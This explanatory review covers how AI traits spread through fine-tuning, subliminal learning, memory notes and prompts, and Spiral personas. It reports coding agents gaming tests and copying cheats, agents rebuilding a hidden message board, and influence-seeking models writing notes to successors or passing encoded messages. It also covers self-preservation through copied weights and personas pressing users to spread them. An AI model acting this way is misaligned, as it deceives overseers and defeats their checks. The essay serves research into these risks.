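OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait that grew over several generations of its products. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the company noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4. It traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in all other responses.

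During training, creature mentions also grew in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written answers as training data reinforced the habit, and it found many mentions of goblins in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality, so a was above 1 for goblins. OpenAI didn't measure how much of the growth came from the reward and how much from reused text.

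Controlled experiments suggest that training each model on the previous model's output rarely strengthens a trait on its own. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism, misanthropy and a "misaligned" persona that gives bad advice. Each model then wrote examples to fine-tune the next. Every new model started from the same original weights, so the trait could pass only through the text.

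With enough examples, the traits mostly persisted or faded, and one lasted for at least 20 generations without growing. In a few runs with little data, traits did grow. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples of it and each later model wrote 30 or 40. With 26 starting examples, it had almost disappeared by the sixth generation. The researchers repeated one of the growing runs ten times with different random seeds, and the trait did not grow in any of the repeats. When models wrote documents instead of answers, 12 of 270 runs showed growth, defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Growth usually made the models less coherent, and one ended up answering mostly in emojis.

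Growth was much more reliable under direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and kept training the same weights from round to round. Every round pushed the model further from the original, whereas a model trained to imitate another stops changing once the two match. Restarting from the original weights each round mostly eliminated the growth.

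This experiment shows what would happen if raters consistently preferred the newest model's answers, but not whether real raters do. Sycophancy is a plausible case, since users often prefer sycophantic answers. Roe and colleagues also cite research in which training a model on its own output strengthened its preference for its own writing. If developers used that model as a rater, it would favour data that resembled its own output.

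Biases may grow more easily than the personas in these experiments. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested how well models identified people's occupations from short biographies. A fairness gap in their accuracy generally widened over successive rounds of training on synthetic text, before their general knowledge declined much. With human-written text, the gap stayed roughly level. Roe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a political bias grew as GPT-2 trained on its own articles. Bias may even grow without retraining. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) cites a 15–30% rise in bias when models repeatedly continued a text.

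### How unrelated data can carry a trait

Developers can search training data for mentions of goblins and delete them, but this won't help if a trait passes through text that never mentions it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, they give a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) saying that it loves cats. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher and never sees the instruction about cats, but it may still name cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

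Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this with a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that shifts its behaviour when researchers add it. They estimated the teacher's vector as

v = average activity with the cat instruction − average activity with a neutral instruction

Adding this vector makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model that learns to imitate those numbers learns a similar vector, so it also comes to favour cats.

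The researchers tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, using 10,000 examples per student. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned vector removed more than half of the preference. The vectors also helped predict which of 16 animals students would learn to prefer. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change the original model's preferences, and students didn't learn to prefer any of these four animals. Still, the vector didn't account for the whole effect in Qwen.

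The signal can be simple. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recorded how often a teacher began its answers with each number, then drew random numbers with the same frequencies. Training on these draws preserved 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models, so the order and context of the numbers must matter more in OLMo.

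### Whether the effect depends on the training method

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank sets how many independent directions of change it can learn. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on 10,000 examples from a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure was 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

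The effect also depended on the exact prompt. At rank 32, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt from the test. In similar tests with cats and eagles, most of the effect came from how the model processed the word "Qwen" in that prompt.

Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a common variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small Pythia model while training all its weights with plain gradient descent, which needed a much larger step size than Adam. So neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary. The earlier failures may have come from unsuitable step sizes or too few examples, in which case LoRA makes the effect easier to produce but doesn't cause it.

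Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, provide further evidence that the student's training can be the obstacle. Their method, SALVE, puts the hidden effect into words by searching for the system prompt that best predicts the data. In theory, this should recover the teacher's prompt, because a candidate prompt's average prediction error is

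constant + KL(model with the teacher's prompt ‖ model with the candidate prompt)

The KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at the teacher's own prompt. Nobody can check every possible prompt, so SALVE starts with gradient descent, which finds 128 vectors that act like a prompt but needn't correspond to words. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in plain language, and builds the reply sentence by sentence, keeping whichever versions best predict the numbers.

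On data about four animals, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best earlier method did so in 7, and the others in none. SALVE also identified the trait in some data that hadn't changed the student. When Hu and colleagues altered the student's training, for example by adding meaningless tokens to its system prompt, models that had shown no subliminal learning began to show it. So if one student shows no subliminal learning from a dataset, a developer can't conclude that the dataset is harmless.

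SALVE could help developers inspect data before they train on it, but it was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. A motive built up by reinforcement learning might not match any short prompt either.

### Students that learn a neighbouring trait

A trait can change as it passes from a teacher model to its student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhao and Zhong tested sets of 30 animals, colours or cities across several models and kinds of data. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those, a closely related trait did. For example, training on data from a teacher that preferred vermilion raised the student's log-probability of answering "red" by 10.89, but of answering "vermilion" by only 0.16.

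Traits can also compete. Zhao and Zhong told teacher models to love two colours at once. They tested 50 pairs of colours that shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions and 50 that shifted it in opposing directions. Students preferred one colour more and the other less than a control student did in 22% of the similar pairs and 58% of the opposing pairs.

A lineage of models might lose the trait it started with while a related one grows, and a single factor for each trait can't represent that shift. If influence-seeking changed in this way, later models might end up with a similar but more common disposition, such as eagerness to please graders.

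### How much a shared base model matters

In most of these experiments, the teacher and student share a base model, the weights they had before fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues varied the pairing by training students on numbers from many teachers. They looked for runs in which a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. The table shows their results for Pythia.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
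|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer doesn't require a shared base, but the gains in the table are far larger with one. The table leaves out unsuccessful runs, so the typical run between unrelated models gained even less than it suggests. The difference was smaller in OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 points for different ones.

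When students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, teacher-student pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. Those probabilities can reveal the teacher's preference more directly because they cover every possible token, including animal names. In one version of the experiment, leaving animal names out of the calculation sharply reduced transfer.

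Ordinary prose can also carry a preference between models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about subjects such as New York City and Stalin from one model family to another. These results contradict Blank and colleagues' claim that subliminal learning doesn't work between models. Their explanation, that different models represent the same concept differently, may still account for why number sequences transfer preferences so weakly.

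### Ten generations of owls

A trait that passes to one student model may weaken over later generations. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, steered teachers towards undesirable behaviour, then trained students on harmless data the teachers generated. The transfer ratio was 0.25–0.32 for Llama-2 once the steering was strong enough, and up to 0.61 for Qwen2.5. If the ratio were 0.61 at every step, about 23% of the behaviour would remain after three generations.

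Vo and colleagues followed a hidden trait for longer. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name owls in every answer about animals. Each generation then wrote 30,000 number sequences for the next, which started again from the original weights. Across three lineages, owls appeared in 55.6% of answers in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. Over those nine steps, the average factor was

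a = (0.211 / 0.556)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90

At that rate the trait would halve every six or seven generations, but the decline slowed: a, the fraction of the trait kept from one generation to the next, rose from about 0.86 in the early steps to 0.93 in the later ones. Ten generations weren't enough to show whether the trait would disappear or level off. The researchers chose two of the three lineages because an unusually large share of their teachers' number sequences passed the filter, so the trait might fade faster in other lineages.

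A trait can also remain in a model that doesn't show it. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction that training on owls had produced. The researchers then took the change that a tenth-generation student had learned and added it to the original model's activity. The original model mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers, even without the prompt. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait that is still in the weights. Vo and colleagues didn't test whether a model that never shows the trait can still pass it on.

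### What raises and lowers the factor

Several things can raise a trait's factor, mostly by changing what data models write or what developers keep:

- A reward or a rater favours text that shows the trait, as happened with the goblins.
- The trait occurs in a model that produces more usable data. Vo and colleagues' eight teachers all named owls in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The lineage that began with the lowest share died out.
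- Developers keep training the same weights instead of starting again, as in the DPO experiment.

Other things lower it:

- Fresh human data dilutes the trait. If people wrote half of the training data and this halved the transfer, a factor of 1.3 would become 0.65.
- Filtering removes visible traits. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. Much less is known about hidden traits, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.
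- A different base model weakens hidden transfer, at least through number sequences.

A model with an influence-seeking pattern could try to pass that pattern on to its successors. It could give high scores to answers that resemble its own, write training examples that pass the filters and encourage its goal, or publish manifestos for future models to learn from. A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode has no reason to do any of this. Reusing model-written data could therefore give influence-seeking an advantage over reward-seeking that it lacks in ordinary training, particularly if selection acts on whole lineages of models. But the influence-seeking model would have to predict which data developers will keep, and developers might discard its data if these efforts lowered the quality of its work.

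None of these experiments tested influence-seeking. They tracked preferences for animals and colours, several personas, social biases and a verbal habit. The closest was the misaligned persona, which gave bad advice but didn't try to shape its successors. A direct test would start two lineages from equally skilled models, only one of which tries to preserve its own tendencies through the data it writes and rates. If those tendencies were passed on more strongly in that lineage than in the other, under the same filters, that would be evidence that seeking influence helps a pattern gain it.

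## How patterns spread in deployment through memory, prompts and personas

A model can also pass a disposition to later copies of itself without any training. A language model's behavior depends on its weights and its context, the text it reads before it acts, and companies run the same weights many times with different contexts. If a coding agent writes in a shared notes file that the tests in some folder accept hard-coded answers, a later copy may read the note and hard-code answers for those tests. The weights haven't changed, so deleting the note could be enough to end the habit.

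Text can reach other agents in several ways. Many agents have a memory, a store of notes that survives from one session to the next. Agents on the same project read the same files and may send each other messages. People also copy prompts from one model to another. The prompt behind Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, leaked, and *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) used it to call up the same persona in 12 models.

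The removal test is much easier to apply to a text than to a circuit. A researcher can delete the text from the context, run the model again and compare the probabilities.

Whether a text spreads depends on how many agents read it and how often a reader passes it on. If each carrier reaches n new agents, and each of those becomes a carrier with probability p, the number of carriers multiplies by about n × p each round. When p is 0.2, a carrier has to reach more than five new agents for the number of carriers to grow. Growth slows once most agents have seen the text.

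### Cheating in teams of coding agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this kind of spread in 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming task with one test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited special-casing the tests and allowed agents to stop and report the problem.

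When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was empty and teams had nothing to copy, 33% of agents also cheated. A follow-up traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. Information about the scoring therefore seems to have produced the first cheats, which then spread through the record.

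An experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a cleaner measure of the spread. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the model that Vaid used most, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent later ones. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In training, a low reward weakens whatever produced the behaviour, but rejected code stays in a shared record, where the next agent can still see how to pass the test.

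Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying wasn't the only cause. In a separate experiment, cheating rose from zero to 14% when agents saw six honest teammates fail the test.

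The habit of cheating mostly stayed in the context where it had formed. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The habit lasted longer within a single conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record.

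The cheat spread because it solved a problem the next agent also had, even though nothing in this set-up gave an agent a reason to spread it.

### Why influence-seeking values might spread further

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Mallen argues that values aimed at long-term influence are especially likely to spread through memory, because they give an AI a reason to write to its future copies. He imagines an AI that sometimes dislikes how its company handles AI welfare. Usually it makes some small change and moves on, but occasionally it leaves a note, in a memory that people can't read, to make later copies care more. Over time, the concern could become strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the company.

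A model with a memory can spread its own values to later sessions by writing them down. As with training data for successor models, this would give influence-seeking an edge over motives limited to the current task. Suppose that 1% of sessions contain a long-term value and leave a note about it, that each note reaches 20 later sessions, and that 10% of those adopt the value. Each session with the value then produces two more, and after five rounds the value appears in about 32% of sessions.

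Testing before release could easily miss this, because the value might become common only after months of accumulated notes, which testers can't readily recreate. But in May 2025, Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" and knew of no clear examples.

A reader replied in the comments that selection among text memories should be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, because the weights stay fixed and it is hard to find a text that turns a well-behaved model into a schemer. Selection for patience is also slow, since if a note is kept only if it passes a review six months later, there are only two rounds of selection a year. At that rate, a pattern with a 5% advantage per round would need decades to become common, and notes that spread faster would probably crowd it out. The reader expected memory to spread faults developers had already seen in training, such as sloppy work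 and cheating on tests, before it spread a desire for power.

The reply was that deployment gives an AI more reason to think ahead. Work done in a training episode usually disappears when the episode ends, but an agent on a long project may want later copies to continue the project in the same way. The reader accepted this but still expected scheming texts to be rare as long as memories consist of text.

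*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Mallen's claim. The researchers used prompts to make agents misaligned in situations where the agents couldn't yet act on their goals, then checked whether a later agent with ordinary instructions would read the first agent's notes and carry out the goal. This happened in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal, and in 18% when the prompt described only what the agent cared about.

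The 58% figure partly measures obedience, because the prompt could suggest carrying the goal into later sessions. The 18% figure is better evidence that values alone can lead an agent to write to its successors. But both figures combine power-seeking with goals such as refusing legitimate requests, so they don't show that influence-seeking values spread better than others. Das and colleagues also had to supply the values, since current models generally don't pursue such goals.

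A pattern may not spread further when an agent promotes it. In one of Vaid's experiments, the cheating agent recommended its approach in the team chat. Of the 84 agents that saw the recommendation, 53 cheated, compared with 54 of the 84 that saw only the code. The recommendation had no visible effect, but this was a weak test because it was a single message about code the agents could already see.

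Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) extends Mallen's kind of argument to groups. Ambitious goals often require more resources than one agent has, so agents with such goals have more reason to recruit others. The groups that survive attempts to stop them should also tend to be the most persistent.

Anderson finds mixed evidence for this in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have looked for one another mainly after getting stuck. OpenAI cleared their message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. But the group stayed focused on the answers to its test. He adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so the board may have gathered agents that were already misbehaving more than it corrupted well-behaved ones.

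### Text that asks for its own copying

Some texts, such as chain letters, include a request to pass them on. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that malicious prompts could copy themselves between connected agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread by persuading agents to adopt them and share them with others. They tested small teams of coding agents and long chains of agents that met briefly, and used another language model to search for versions of the ideas that spread well.

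Some of these ideas passed through many agents. Harmful ones generally spread less well than harmless ones, and models differed greatly in how easily they adopted the ideas. A short warning in an agent's instructions almost completely stopped the spread. Giving agents a task also reduced it, because they often worked on the task and didn't pass the idea on.

In some chains, the text kept spreading while its original message faded. Each agent reworded the idea and mixed it with the instructions it already had. Selection favored text that agents passed on, whether or not it kept its original goal. This is a problem for any influence-seeking pattern that relies on text, because the text may keep spreading after it stops serving the pattern's goal.

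There is little evidence of such spread outside experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts, none of them very successful. *frontier labs need an antimemetics division*, a 2026 post, describes the spread of ideas among language models as "remarkably tame" so far, apart from the incident with OpenAI's agents.

A pattern can also spread between agents without an explicit request. *Thought Virus* (2026) gave one agent a bias by adding seemingly unrelated text to its prompt. The bias spread through a network of six agents, weakening but not disappearing.

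### Spiral personas

In 2025, people helped spread a family of AI personas that Lopez (2025) called Spiral personas. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she wanted to learn what chatbots were doing in conversations with users who had developed psychosis. She read through hundreds, possibly thousands, of public Reddit accounts and a few other websites. Few of the cases she found involved psychosis. More often, a chatbot took on a persona that claimed to have awakened, talked constantly about spirals and consciousness, and got its user to promote its interests, which included awakening more personas.

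Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025 and only a few cases until the start of April, when the number rose sharply. Nearly all seemed to begin with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. In the typical case she described, the user introduced the persona on Reddit in May, often with a long manifesto written by the AI. By June the two had a project, such as a website or a campaign for AI rights, and by July the AI was writing almost all of the user's comments. Activity declined in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, although OpenAI restored the model within days in response to a user campaign.

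The rise began before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of late April, so that update could not have started it. Lopez suspected an update from late March. Users also attributed the rise to a feature, released on April 10, that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats.

The personas spread through two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a Spiral persona in a new chat. A "spore" is a fuller description of one particular persona, which lets a user restore it later or move it elsewhere. It was fairly common for users to move a persona to another company's model, often at the AI's suggestion. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after the release of GPT-5, they produced a Spiral persona about half the time. Many manifestos were openly intended for the training data of future models, which could then acquire the personas' dispositions from the text.

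The study is good evidence that these personas existed and that people shared prompts for them. It can't show how common they were, because Lopez had no defined population from which to draw a representative sample. She looked for accounts that fitted the pattern and would have missed users who kept their conversations private. Her impression that most cases were harmful therefore can't be generalized to all users. People also wrote or edited some of the posts, so it's often unclear whose idea a manifesto was. In her trials of seeds, she judged the results herself and reported no comparison with ordinary prompts.

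Similar personas may also have appeared in different chats without any copying. Lopez noticed that some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, and took this as a sign that the themes had arisen independently. One model talking to millions of people could easily produce the same themes repeatedly. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that when a language model wrote self-spreading texts from scratch, 96% contained themes of consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of texts that had gone through selection. Talk of resonance appeared in 29% of the texts written from scratch and 22% of the selected ones. Removing such themes made the texts somewhat less effective on average, so selection might still favour them a little.

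People disagree about whether the personas wanted to spread. Lopez thought it most likely that they had fallen into a self-perpetuating pattern without malice, but she took seriously the possibility that some were acting deliberately. One commenter on her post objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who believe a sentient being needs their help will naturally post its messages out of misguided altruism. The commenter added that describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe, would explain little.

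Lopez replied that a host can be happy and willing and still have a parasite. She had tried to write that most cases were harmless, but couldn't honestly do so.

The critic is right that we can't predict which of these texts people will share without knowing what they believe the texts are. But a text that people share because it convinces them an AI needs help still spreads through its own effects, so the feedback is real even if their motives are good.

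Reddit posts can't show whether a persona seeks influence, because a character that asks to survive may only be continuing the story it is in. A researcher could tell a persona that its user will share it only if it stops talking about spirals, then see whether it stops. But it might stop only to please the user.

### Transmission routes and harm to users

*Persona Parasitology*, a post from February 2026, describes what biology would predict if Spiral personas really did behave like parasites. It treats the underlying idea, not the persona, as what spreads, so even a kind and sincere persona could belong to a harmful strain. A biological parasite can harm its host more and still spread if it doesn't need the host to be healthy. The post applies this reasoning to four routes of spread.

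| Route | What spreading requires of the user | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship | Keeps returning for weeks or months | Lower |
| Posts on public forums | Stays well enough to post and persuade | Higher |
| Text left for future training data | Uploads the text once | Potentially highest |
| Messages between AIs | Nothing, once people aren't involved | Unclear |

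*Persona Parasitology* predicts that distinct strains will appear within about a year, each suited to a particular transmission route. Behaviour that helps a persona survive transfer, such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights, should persist, while decorative features such as spirals should drift. If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. Harm should split into many mild cases and some severe ones, with fewer in between. The post suggests checking these predictions in late 2026 and acknowledges that if the phenomenon still looks uniform then, that would be evidence against strong selection.

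The limited evidence available by December 2026 doesn't support these predictions. One commenter on the post wrote that new cases at scale seemed to have ended with GPT-4o. If so, the personas depended more on one model's weights than on texts that could move between models. This is one person's impression, though, and there seems to be no later count of cases to check it against. As the post acknowledged, a shrinking population would also have had little chance to split into strains.

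Spirals don't seem to have disappeared either. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (August 2026) reports that imagery has converged in many communities interested in AI sentience, with the spiral at the centre. But it cites Lopez's 2025 post for the spiral, so it is weak evidence about what happened after that. An experimental chain from Papadopoulos and colleagues partly supports the prediction. It began with a message about AI welfare, and after many transfers the stance on AI rights had disappeared but the idea of a continuing chain of minds had survived.

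The prediction about evasion is hard to check. Lopez had already seen two personas exchange encoded messages in 2025, so another example wouldn't show that personas had adapted to new countermeasures. Someone would need to compare the personas before and after a company tried to suppress them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (March 2026) describes severe cases from users' own conversations, including a user who came to believe that they had to kill OpenAI employees. Private relationships can evidently be very harmful. The study doesn't refute a prediction about average harm on different routes, because it covers delusional conversations rather than a cross-section of users. It was also published too soon after the prediction to show any change.

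Severe harm in a private chat would usually do little to help a persona spread, and it could end the relationship, so selection among personas explains such harm poorly. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to agree with its users, including those who were becoming delusional.

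## What is being selected: weights, personas, prompts or lineages

The Spiral personas have at least two possible explanations, an agreeable model and a catchy set of prompts. If the model explains them, training selected something in GPT-4o's weights, and the personas should fade once OpenAI withdraws the model. If the prompts explain them, users selected texts that could outlast any one model. Biologists have long had a similar argument about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups.

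### Replicators and interactors

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection in "The Units of Selection" (1970). Individuals must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must tend to inherit them. These conditions don't refer to genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cells, organisms and whole populations could all meet them.

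Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that genes have a special role because organisms die, while copies of their genes can last for millions of years. He called anything that gets copied a "replicator" and thought successful replicators would last long and produce many accurate copies. He later called organisms the "vehicles" of their genes. The philosopher David Hull thought this word made organisms sound too passive. In "Individuality and Selection" (1980), he proposed "interactor" for anything that interacts as a whole with its environment, so that its success or failure affects which replicators spread.

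In the coding example, a note saying that certain tests accept hard-coded answers is a replicator. The agent that reads the note and passes the tests is an interactor, and its success makes the note more likely to stay in the file.

Groups can be interactors too. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways for a group to succeed. Its members can leave many offspring, or the group can produce many new groups. Similarly, a team of AI agents might grow, or a company might set up more teams like it.

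### Five candidates compared

| Candidate | What copies it | How faithfully | How fast | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Nothing on its own; training strengthens or weakens it | It can change with every update | Every training step | The error or reward |
| Whole weights | A company's computers, or anyone who downloads an open model | Exactly | Minutes to copy, often months to produce a new version | Developers and customers |
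| Persona | A model that re-creates it after training or from a prompt | Depends on the model | One conversation | Developers in training, users afterwards |
| Prompt or memory | People and agents | Exactly if they paste it, loosely if they reword it | Seconds | Users, agents and anyone who can delete it |
| Lineage | Nothing, unless it branches | A hidden liking for owls lost about 10% of its strength per generation | Often months per generation | Developers and the market |

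Prompts and memories fit Lewontin's conditions best. They vary, people and agents copy them, and a change of wording can affect who passes them on.

Circuits vary in strength and compete for the same learning signal, but they don't have offspring. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection doesn't require offspring, only that each version resemble the one before. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports this with simulations of populations whose members never reproduce. A circuit can therefore undergo selection without being a replicator, but it can spread beyond its model only if someone copies the weights or the model's output carries the trait.

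Computers copy a model's full set of weights so accurately that a million running copies of one release are still a single variant. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* likewise treats most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they multiply without mutating. New variants of a model appear mainly when developers train it again, and the developers choose most of the changes.

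In Hull's scheme, a lineage is what changes over time as a result of selection. A lineage can also itself be selected, as when a company drops one line of models and continues another. But AI lineages mix, because models learn from one another's output and companies borrow one another's methods. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less effect when improvements spread so freely between lineages.

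Self-preservation would also look different depending on the unit. The post *Persona self-replication experiment* gives the example of an instance, a single running conversation, which might try to keep the user engaged to prolong the conversation. A model that identified with its weights might try to copy them to another computer. If it identified with its persona, it might ask the user to save a prompt, which would look much less like an escape.

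### When a pattern wins in every team and loses overall

Selection can act on several of these units at once, and in different directions. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the effects:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

For teams of equal size, z is the share of a team's agents that carry some trait, and w is the number of copies the team leaves per original agent. A bar marks an average over all teams. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if teams with more carriers grow faster and negative if they grow more slowly. The last term averages the change in z within teams, weighting each team by its growth. Frank's simpler equation omits this term because it assumes that each variant stays the same.

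Suppose two teams have ten agents each, and some agents carry a note urging others to copy it. The first team has 8 carriers and the second has 2. Within each team, carriers leave 1.2 times as many copies of themselves as the other agents do. But the company prefers the second team's work, so an agent without the note leaves 0.5 copies in the first team and 1.5 in the second.

| | First team | Second team | Both teams |
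|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers before | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Carriers after | 4.8 of 5.8 (83%) | 3.6 of 15.6 (23%) | 8.4 of 21.4 (39%) |

The note's share rises in both teams and falls overall. In Price's equation, w is 0.58 for the first team and 1.56 for the second, with an average of 1.07, so

1.07 × Δz̄ = −0.147 + 0.032 = −0.115

Dividing by 1.07 gives a fall of about 11 percentage points. The company's choice between teams outweighs the gain inside them.

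The fall in the note's overall share is temporary if the rates stay the same. The second team soon supplies nearly all the agents, and the share of carriers within that team keeps rising. The overall share reaches a low of about 33% after three rounds and passes 50% again in the eighth. It would stay down longer only if the company kept forming teams with different shares of carriers, or if the note slowed down any team it spread through.

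The covariance term can also mislead. If the company copied both teams equally, the first would still grow to 11.6 agents and the second to only 10.4, because the first has more carriers. The term would be positive even though nobody had chosen between the teams. Okasha calls this a cross-level by-product. The equation divides up a change correctly, but it doesn't show why a team grew.

### How training selects a persona

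Selection of personas inside a model works differently, because it doesn't require copies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

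The idea could explain why a model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely than most programmers to be malicious, so the model may have learned that the Assistant is malicious too.

Bayes's rule shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a model initially gives a 95% probability to a conscientious Assistant, who would insert a hole 1% of the time, and 5% to a malicious one, who would do so 50% of the time. After one example with a hole, the probability of the malicious character is

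(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%

If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters might have written it 90% of the time, and the probability would have stayed at 5%. This matches the finding that models don't become broadly misaligned when the prompt requests the insecure code. Real training doesn't follow Bayes's rule exactly, and a single example shifts a model far less.

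The calculation has the same form as Frank's equation. A character's probability replaces its share of the population, and fitness is how well the character predicts the training example compared with the average. An influence-seeking character could therefore become more probable whenever the rewarded behaviour looked like something it would do, even if its desire for influence did not contribute to earning the reward.

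Such a character may also come from fiction. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a standard example in stories about AI takeover, so the model was probably continuing a familiar story.

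Evidence from inside models also supports the theory. Researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on third-person stories about human characters can transfer their traits to the Assistant. This suggests that the model's representations of the Assistant and other characters overlap. But the transfer is harder to explain as inference from evidence, since the stories provide no direct evidence about who the Assistant is.

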